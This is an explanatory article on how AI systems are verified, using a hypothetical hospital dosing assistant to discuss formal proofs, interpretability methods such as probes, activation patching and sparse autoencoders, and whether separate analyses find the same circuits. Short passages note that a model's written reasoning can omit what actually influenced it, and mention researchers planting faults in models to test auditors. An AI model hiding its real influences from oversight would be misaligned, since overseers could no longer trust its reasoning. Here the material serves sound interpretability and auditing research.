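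Littlewood and Strigini raised a version of this objection in 1993. A proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. For example, a proof about the assistant that treats its arithmetic as exact may not hold on a server where rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. They also warned that proofs can contain errors, and that a faulty proof leaves people knowing nothing about the true failure rate. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting evidence of how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

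Proof is more practical for the conventional code around the model. Littlewood describes safety systems in which a complex main system has a much simpler backup. No one would believe that the main system is perfect, but a proof might make it very likely that the backup is. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is one chance in 100 that the backup contains any fault at all, then

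chance that both fail ≤ 1/10,000 × 1/100 = one in a million

Each of the two claims is modest enough to support with evidence, whereas testing the combined system directly would take millions of trials. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault. Littlewood finds this more plausible than two complex programs failing independently.

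The hospital could build its assistant this way by having the model enter the drug, the amount per dose and the number of doses a day in separate fields. A short program would multiply the last two and block any total above the guide's maximum. Engineers could prove that the program never lets through a total above the maximum for the drug entered. They couldn't prove that the model had entered the drug the nurse asked about, and they would have to stop it from mentioning doses anywhere else in its answer. They would also need to check that the program and the assistant were independent. If both read the maximum from the same outdated page, the program would approve the assistant's mistake.

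## What do interpretability methods measure?

Changing a figure in the guide can show that the assistant's answer depends on it, but not how the network uses it to produce the answer. Interpretability researchers have several methods for studying that process, but people often draw stronger conclusions from the results than the measurements support.

### Why weights don't read like code

A single weight has no fixed meaning, unlike the line of the dose calculator that takes the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a ReLU neuron multiplies its input by 3 on the way in and its output by 0.5 on the way out. Changing those weights to 30 and 0.05 leaves the network's output the same for every input. The size of a weight therefore means little until the reader knows what the weights around it do, and those depend on others in turn. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022)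 attributes the difficulty to complex non-linear interactions between densely connected layers.

Researchers therefore mostly study *activations*, the numbers a model computes from a particular text. GPT-2 small, which many of these experiments use, keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token. Each of its 12 layers computes new values from these lists and adds them to the numbers already there. A layer contains 12 *attention heads*, which move information from one token's list to another's, and a block of neurons that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to score each possible next token.

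### Input attribution

*Input attribution* gives each token in the prompt a score for how much the output depends on it. Two common scores are

gradient: *g*ₜ = |∂*y*/∂*x*ₜ|

leave-one-out: Δₜ = |*y*(all tokens) − *y*(all tokens except *t*)|

where *y* is an output, such as the probability of "4,000", and *x*ₜ stands for the numbers that represent token *t*. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Leave-one-out deletes the token and runs the model again.

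If the figure on the guide's page gets a high score, the assistant's answer depends on that figure in this prompt. The score doesn't show that the model copied the figure, since the page might have prompted it to recall the same number from training. A low score is weaker evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the figure. The gradient can be close to zero because the output has levelled off, and if the page prints the maximum twice, deleting just one copy may change nothing.

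For each token, an attention head gives the tokens it can draw on weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of information from them. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether a large weight is a sign that a token was important. It used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, and compared their attention weights with the two scores above. The comparison used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the average correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out.

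Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the network gave a large weight to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" produced the same prediction. They argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible, and that a picture of the attention weights therefore doesn't explain the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the second argument. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each review, and no trained network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter were able to train whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, but the differences were less extreme. They then passed the weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out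 of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides an explanation, though not the only possible one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter are more convincing about alternative weights, but the weak correlations are still a good reason not to use attention to rank words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends methods designed for that purpose instead. Transformers pose a further problem because after a few layers, the list for "waste" also contains information from other words. A large attention weight shows that one head drew heavily on one position, but not what the head took from there or whether later layers used it.

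### Probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether the assistant's activations distinguish questions about children from questions about adults. They collect activations from a thousand questions, label each question, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

probabilities of the labels = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, training sets the numbers in *A* and *b*, and softmax is the temperature formula with *T* equal to 1. The model's own weights don't change.

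If the probe is right on 95% of new questions, the activations contain information about the patient's age group. But so does the question itself, which may include the words "six-year-old". A powerful probe might learn to infer the age group from such words, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe's abilities more than the model's.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be label 17. Grammar is no help in predicting such labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

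selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on parts of speech, but the larger one can memorise arbitrary labels almost as accurately as it predicts parts of speech, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

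Critics have questioned whether random labels make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that looked unselective because it reached 74% accuracy on the control task, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

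A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. To rule this out, the paper compares each probe with a control trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls.

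Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. The assistant's activations could record that the patient is a child even if the computation that chooses the dose does not use that information. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* does this by replacing one internal value with the value it has on a different input. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the effect of a component *e* as

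*S*(*e*) = *Y*(*x*, *e* takes its value from *x*′) − *Y*(*x*)

where *x* is the normal input, *x*′ is an altered one and *Y* is some measure of the output.

The standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". For *Y*, Wang and colleagues used the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which at a temperature of 1 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. To measure the effect of one attention head, a researcher would:

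1. Run the model on the normal sentence and record the difference, say 3.5.
2. Run it on an altered sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
3. Run the normal sentence again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers recompute. Suppose the difference is now 2.0.
4. Subtract to get an effect of −1.5.

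The head therefore carried information that helped the model predict "Mary". To find heads that affect the output directly, Wang and colleagues used a refinement called *path patching*, which replaces a value only along chosen connections. Three heads in the later layers contributed strongly to the right answer. These "name movers" gave an average of 59% of their attention to the right name and copied whatever name they attended to. Two other heads made the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues then traced back from the name movers and found heads that direct the name movers' attention away from the repeated name and, further back, heads that detect the repetition. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

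The altered sentence determines what the experiment can find. If the researcher changes only the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", but one name still appears twice. A component that detects only whether some name is repeated would have the same value in both sentences, so its measured effect would be zero however much the model relied on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several such alterations and the property each one traces.

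The direction of copying also matters, because an experiment in one direction can miss components that the other would find. Putting an altered value into the normal run tests whether the normal value is *necessary*, while putting a normal value into the altered run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the answer. If a model needs two components together, disrupting either one will break the behaviour, but restoring only one won't repair it. If each component is enough by itself, restoring either one will repair the behaviour, but disrupting only one won't break it.

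### From scores to a circuit

A score from one sentence may reflect something peculiar to that sentence, so researchers average over many pairs of normal and altered inputs:

*Ŝ*(*e*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *S*ᵢ(*e*)

Researchers then choose a cut-off and keep the components whose average effect exceeds it. These components and the connections between them form the *circuit*. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads. When they used the difference in scores as their measure, this rule found only one of the three name movers. The circuit also depends on the sample of sentences.

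Wang and colleagues built their circuit of 26 attention heads by working backwards from the output instead of applying a single cut-off. To test it, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with unrelated names, which removes information about the particular names. The circuit kept 87% of the original difference in scores. This figure measures *faithfulness*, but only for the attention heads, because the researchers left the blocks of neurons in place. When they disabled all the blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

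If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is better evidence for the explanation than the 87%, because the prediction could easily have been false. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

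Exact patching is slow because every component needs its own run on every input. Gradient methods, such as *attribution patching*, estimate all the effects at once:

*S*(*e*) ≈ (value on *x*′ − value on *x*) × ∂*Y*/∂(value)

with the slope taken at the normal input. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields the slopes. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line. Suppose a component's value is 2 on the normal input and 0 on the altered one, and the output rises by 2 as the value goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. The true effect is −2, but the slope at the normal input is zero, so the estimate is zero too. *Integrated gradients* averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. Here the average slope is 1, which gives the right answer of −2.

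The simple gradient estimate can be poor in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that it explained only 27% of the variance in the results of exact patching. Gradient methods make searching large models feasible, but researchers should confirm the components they find with exact patching.

### Backup components and unnatural states

Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The difference in scores fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over. Judged by this test alone, the name movers would have seemed unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such compensation is usually incomplete. In one study, backup components made up about 70% of the lost effect, leaving enough to detect. Still, a small effect can mean either that a component is unimportant or that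 others compensated for its removal.

Patching can also put a model into an internal state that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations, reduced to two numbers, always lie within a circle of radius 1. If a researcher takes the natural point (1, 0) and replaces its second number with the one from another natural point, (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the unnatural state might activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text, and that pathway might produce the answer the researcher expected.

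In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway the model was not using. They added pathways to four language models. These were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then applied *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a direction in the activations that changes the output as expected when patched. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful patches relied mainly on the planted pathways, except where the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. Measuring how far the patched activations were from natural ones did not reliably detect this reliance.

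It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their check can also miss pathways that involve unusual combinations of normal values. The risk seems greatest when an algorithm has searched for a patch that works. Replacing a whole attention head's output with its value from a similar sentence leaves less room to find a misleading patch, though the replacement can still produce an unnatural combination of values.

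### Sparse autoencoders

Patching finds components that matter, but a component may do several jobs. One neuron might respond to drug names, French text and dates, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these uses. It rewrites the activations *h* as a sum of a few learned directions, called *features*, chosen from a list that may contain many thousands. The standard version has three parts:

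encoder: *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

decoder: *ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

loss: ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The encoder computes how active each feature is. The decoder multiplies each feature's activity by its direction, a column of *W*_d, and adds the results to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the loss small over many texts, without changing the language model. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises total activity, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

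Suppose the activations are (1.6, 1.2) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder could use the first two with activities of 1.6 and 1.2, for a total of 2.8, or the third alone with an activity of 2. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the loss favours the single feature. (Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.)

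The training produces numbered features without names. To label one, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common, or asks a language model to do so. If the top passages all give maximum doses, the label might be "maximum dose". The researcher can test this hypothesis by using the label to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. Looking only at the strongest examples can mislead, because the same feature might be weakly active on every number in a table.

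*Steering* tests a feature's influence by adding a multiple of its direction *d*ᵢ to the activations as the model runs:

*h* → *h* + *αd*ᵢ

If adding the "maximum dose" direction makes the assistant mention limits in unrelated answers, the direction can influence the output in a way that fits the label. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction that way without steering. Strong steering also makes unnatural states more likely. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15, and they found that even without steering, the rebuilt activations were distributed differently from the natural ones.

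A low loss shows that the autoencoder can approximate the activations using a few directions at a time. It doesn't show that the model computes with those directions, or that each one corresponds to a single human concept. The part of the activations the autoencoder fails to rebuild may also matter. If no feature represents a patient's age, the model may still represent it in a form the autoencoder missed.

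### Reading the chain of thought

A reasoning model's written working is its *chain of thought*. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, and training rewards working that leads to good answers or reads plausibly. Suppose the assistant writes, "The guide gives a maximum of 4,000 mg, so the answer is 4,000 mg." It could have recalled 4,000 mg from training and then written a sentence that credits the guide, so the sentence is not direct evidence that the figure came from the guide.

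The text also leaves out most of the computation. To choose each token, the model runs through all its layers, producing hundreds or thousands of numbers at each one. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can convey at most about 16 bits of information, so two quite different computations could produce the same sentence.

The chain of thought still differs from an explanation written after the event, because the model reads its own working as it continues. If *q* is the question, *r* the written reasoning and *a* the answer, then

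*P*(*r*, *a* | *q*) = *P*(*r* | *q*) × *P*(*a* | *q*, *r*)

The last term depends on both the question and the reasoning, so the model may use the written steps to reach its answer, bypass them, or do some of each. A tester can find out which by editing the steps. For example, she could change 4,000 to 3,000 in the working, leave the guide's page unchanged and let the model continue. If it answers 3,000 mg, it relied on its written figure. If it answers 4,000 mg, it could get the figure some other way, perhaps by detecting the discrepancy and checking the page again.

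Neither result shows where the original 4,000 came from. To find out, the tester would have to change the guide or patch the activations at the point where the model writes the figure. She can use the chain of thought to decide where to look, and a stated intention to ignore the guide would be worth investigating. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence, since a model can be influenced by something it doesn't mention.

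### The strongest claim for each method

| Method | Quantity measured | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and leave-one-out | Change in the output when a token changes or disappears | The output depends on this token in this text |
| Attention weights | How much a head draws on each position | This head drew mainly on this position |
| Probe | Accuracy on activations, compared with a control task | The activations contain this information |
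| Activation patching | Change in the output when a component takes its value from an altered input | On inputs like these, this component affects the output |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activity of learned directions that approximately rebuild the activations | This direction is active on such texts, and adding it changes the output in this way |
| Chain of thought | Text written before the answer | The model wrote these steps and, if editing them changes the answer, relied on them |

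## Would a second analyst find the same mechanism?

Suppose the hospital asks two analysts to work out, separately, how its assistant gets a maximum dose from the guide. Both work from the same weights and use activation patching, which swaps internal values between inputs and measures the effect on the answer. Each analyst produces a circuit, which is a list of *edges*, the connections between components that seemed to matter. If the lists differ, one analyst may have made a mistake, or both may have used too few questions. The evidence may also fit more than one circuit, so the lists could differ even if neither analyst did anything wrong.

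### Overlap, and two causes of disagreement

Researchers usually compare two lists of edges with the *Jaccard index*:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Two ten-edge circuits that share five edges contain 15 different edges, so their overlap on the Jaccard index is 5/15, or 0.33. If they share nine, it is 9/11, or 0.82. The index weights every edge equally. Differences in size also lower the score, so a ten-edge circuit wholly inside a twenty-edge one scores only 0.5.

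Low overlap can come from noise, which more data reduces, or from a lack of *identifiability*, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind couldn't single out one answer. Weighing a parcel several times on an unsteady scale gives different readings, but their average gets closer to the true weight. Weighing two parcels together gives only their total, however many times the weighing is repeated. Finding the separate weights requires a different measurement, such as weighing one parcel alone.

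In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate circuit. They found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For a given circuit, they also found more than one consistent account of which logical step each neuron performed.

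They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. Each algorithm perfectly matched several groups. XOR has only four possible inputs, so collecting more of them couldn't have ruled out either algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets her do so. The hospital could accept either analyst's circuit if both correctly predicted what the assistant does when a maximum changes. But it couldn't accept either one if it wanted to know which component to monitor and the analysts named different ones.

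### Repeating the analysis on resampled data

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat an analysis with slightly different data and see how much the result changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They used three tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a year that must be later than one in the prompt. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, and used each dataset to look for a circuit.

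Some of the instability was present before anyone chose a circuit. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically about half the mean effect. With the faster gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many inputs reduces this variation. If the standard deviation of an edge's effect is half its mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But the analyst then applies a cut-off, so a small difference in an average can determine whether an edge is included. Suppose ten edges always pass the cut-off and another twenty are so close to it that each passes half the time. Two analyses would typically share 15 of the 25 edges that at least one of them selected, an overlap of 0.6, even though both would include the ten strongest edges.

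Méloux and colleagues measured a similar average overlap of 0.56. It was 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same kind and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They didn't paraphrase the prompts for the verb task, so these averages cover different tasks and don't establish that circuits withstand paraphrasing better than resampling.

The choice of method could matter even more than the data. On the task about years, two ways of analysing one Llama model gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. Their overlap was 0.086, and the maximum possible for circuits of those sizes was 0.36. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so accuracy was no reason to prefer one to the other.

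On the other two tasks, every circuit from this model differed from the full model on more than two thirds of the prompts. Since none of these circuits captures the model's behaviour well, disagreement between them is weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. To reach 0.8, two ten-edge circuits would have to share nine edges. They acknowledge that their overlap measure could miss a stable core surrounded by edges that vary between resamples. They studied only gradient-based searches for circuits, on three simple tasks, and had enough compute for exact patching only in GPT-2 small. They do not claim to have shown that circuits are unidentifiable, because larger samples or better estimates might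 remove part of the instability.

### Would two analysts file the same statement?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, tested whether analysts who made different but defensible choices would file the same description of that logic. It used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John sentences.

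An analyst has to choose how to score edges, what to replace a removed edge with, how to alter the sentences, how to measure a circuit's performance and how strict to make the cut-off. The wording of the prompts and the sample of sentences can vary too. Mahale took the options for all seven from published software and fixed the plan before the main run. A simple program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contributed most and how widely the circuit was spread. Mahale didn't use a language model to write these statements because variation in its output would have mixed with the variation between circuits.

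The plan had 18,480 combinations of choices. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. More than half of these produced no circuit that met the cut-off rule, so only 7,561 led to a statement. Mahale compared these statements in pairs and found that 73.2% of the pairs differed. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the early layers were responsible and the circuit was widely spread. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that the late layers were responsible and the circuit was small.

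Mahale proposes that a company should file such a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses agree on it, and considers thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. The most common statement, at 41.1%, is below all three. The Act doesn't contain this rule, and the passages of it that the preprint quotes don't require a circuit.

Some of the disagreement could come from avoidable differences in procedure. When Mahale compared only analyses that measured performance in the same way, the share of differing pairs fell to 59.4%, a bigger drop than standardising any other single choice produced. Circuit size mattered more, but when the statement named only the layers and Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour occurs.

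Mahale also replaced the discovered circuits with random ones of the same sizes. The table shows how often two circuits led to different statements when the statements included circuit size.

| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size only | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Ten edges each | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 edges each | 51.3% | 0% |

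Random circuits appear more consistent than the discovered ones in the first row because a random circuit of 1,000 edges touches all 156 components of GPT-2 small and so always produces the same statement. Large random circuits therefore agree perfectly without explaining anything. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the discovered circuits are more consistent there, which suggests that they contain some real information about the model. Ten-edge circuits make up about half of the pairs in that row and account for most of the advantage.

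The study doesn't establish how often analysts would disagree about a large model, because it covers only one behaviour of one small model. A larger model has more components for analysts to disagree about, but Mahale says it isn't obvious how this would affect the rate of disagreement. When the preprint appeared, Mahale had planned but not run a replication on a model with 160 million parameters, which is still tiny compared with current commercial models. The surviving analyses are also unbalanced, since one of the four performance measures supplied 52% of them instead of the planned 25%.

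### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

The hospital's analysts might instead train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Training starts from random weights, so the analysts would start from different weights unless they used the same seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the effect of changing only the seed.

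The features come out in a different order each time, so they first paired each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction that the encoder uses to detect it and another that the decoder uses to rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared only if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

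By this standard, two autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of them. Two smaller ones, trained on a model with 160 million parameters, shared 42%. Across nine autoencoders trained on that smaller model with different random seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Many of these had a clear interpretation, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An analyst who found no feature for "maximum dose" in one autoencoder couldn't assume that her colleague's would lack one too.

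In June, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the instability is less arbitrary than it looks. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions, an easier standard to meet. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

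They attribute this to different autoencoders dividing up the same region of the activations in different ways. Suppose one analyst finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while the other finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in the first has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so the analysts share no features at a threshold of 0.7.

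Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the regions covered by unstable features were also similar across seeds, but they had an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. The finding therefore narrows down what an unstable feature represents much less than the plane example might suggest. The researchers say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

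In GPT-2, more training reduced the instability but did not remove it. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, which suggests that a shortage of data was not the only cause. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied much smaller amounts of data. Using the strict definition of a shared feature, they compared autoencoders for the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. With one common design, the share of matching features rose from 2.2% after 5 million tokens to 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference long before their features matched.

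Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on more data will eventually lead to the same features under several conditions, including that training finds the best possible solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The second condition fails if there are several equally good ways to divide up a plane, however much data the analysts have. The measured percentages may also overstate how many features would match for analysts who use different seeds. In two of the three examples of matched features that the study prints, the feature has the same number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless the autoencoders started from the same weights.

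Another approach is to change the training so that it favours fewer solutions. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. In a model with 70 million parameters, the share of active features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty disabled about 90% of the features. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit came from having fewer features, but they didn't compare their result with a smaller autoencoder trained without the penalty.

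A convincing description of a feature doesn't show that the feature will recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but a language model could still write high-scoring descriptions of the features.

### Could different circuits do the same thing?

Two analysts who find different circuits could both be right, because their circuits may be different samples of the connections that carry out one computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

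They used a copying task in which a model reads a series of unrelated words, sees the beginning of the series again, and has to supply the word that came next. They varied how common the words were and found 75 circuits in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different edges. An analyst who compared only the lists of edges might have concluded that the models copy rare words by a special mechanism.

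The researchers then tested that conclusion in several ways. Edges found only with rare words improved performance on common words, and edges found only with common words improved performance on rare ones. A core of edges that appeared for most kinds of word achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers also swapped internal values between runs with rare and common words, and found no sign that the model represented them differently.

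These results would mean little if the tests always showed that two circuits do the same thing. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules. After one cue, the models had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, they had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. The researchers confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. The hospital has almost the same question about its assistant, which could be copying a dose from the guide or recalling it from training.

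The way an analyst tests a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits tested this way could both score well because of connections that neither analyst had selected.

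Mahale rejected the same reply for the Mary-and-John circuits. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.015. Their successes and failures were almost unrelated, so the circuits were not interchangeable. However, many of them barely worked. The least accurate size group was right on 51% of sentences, about the same as guessing between the two names. Kappa was also low for the circuits that were right about 95% of the time, but these could still be incomplete copies of one mechanism that make different errors because they leave out different parts.

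The search methods may explain some of the conflict. Mahale used gradient-based methods, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues patched edges and removed those that made little difference. When they tried a gradient-based method on their larger models, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for circuits of the same size from their own method. Their conclusion is also limited, because it mainly concerns one simple copying task, with a smaller check on matching verbs to subjects. Their test could miss accuracy differences of a percentage point or two, and they didn't look for differences within components or between positions in the text.

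To settle the question for the assistant, the hospital's analysts could exchange circuits and test both on new questions, including some with altered maximum doses on the page, keeping only the selected edges. They would compare the answers one by one as well as on average. They would then test only the edges that both circuits contain. If these shared edges follow the altered pages as well as either full circuit does, the other edges are probably incidental. If they do not, the analysts could add back one analyst's edges at a time to see which restore the answer. They should first try the procedure on a small model they have trained both to copy doses and to recall them, to check that the procedure can distinguish copying from recall.

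## Do interpretability findings reveal what tests miss?

Suppose the hospital's two analysts both report a feature that responds to maximum doses. Their agreement is some evidence that the feature is real, but they might also agree because their method reports such a feature for almost any network, even one that has learned nothing. Even if the feature is real, the hospital might have learned just as much with less work by asking the assistant some questions. Researchers have looked for both problems, and they have also planted faults in models to see whether auditors can find them.

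### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, run without the usual correction for many tests, found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A scanner divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and testing each one with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 50 in every 1,000 even when none is responding.

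*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same exercise with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave it random weights instead of trained ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal values correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations but not necessarily the probe's success, because even random weights turn different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with "awful".

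A better check is to run the whole analysis on copies of the model with random weights. If *b* of *R* random copies score at least as high as the trained model, the probability of such a high score from a random network is roughly

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*R* + 1)

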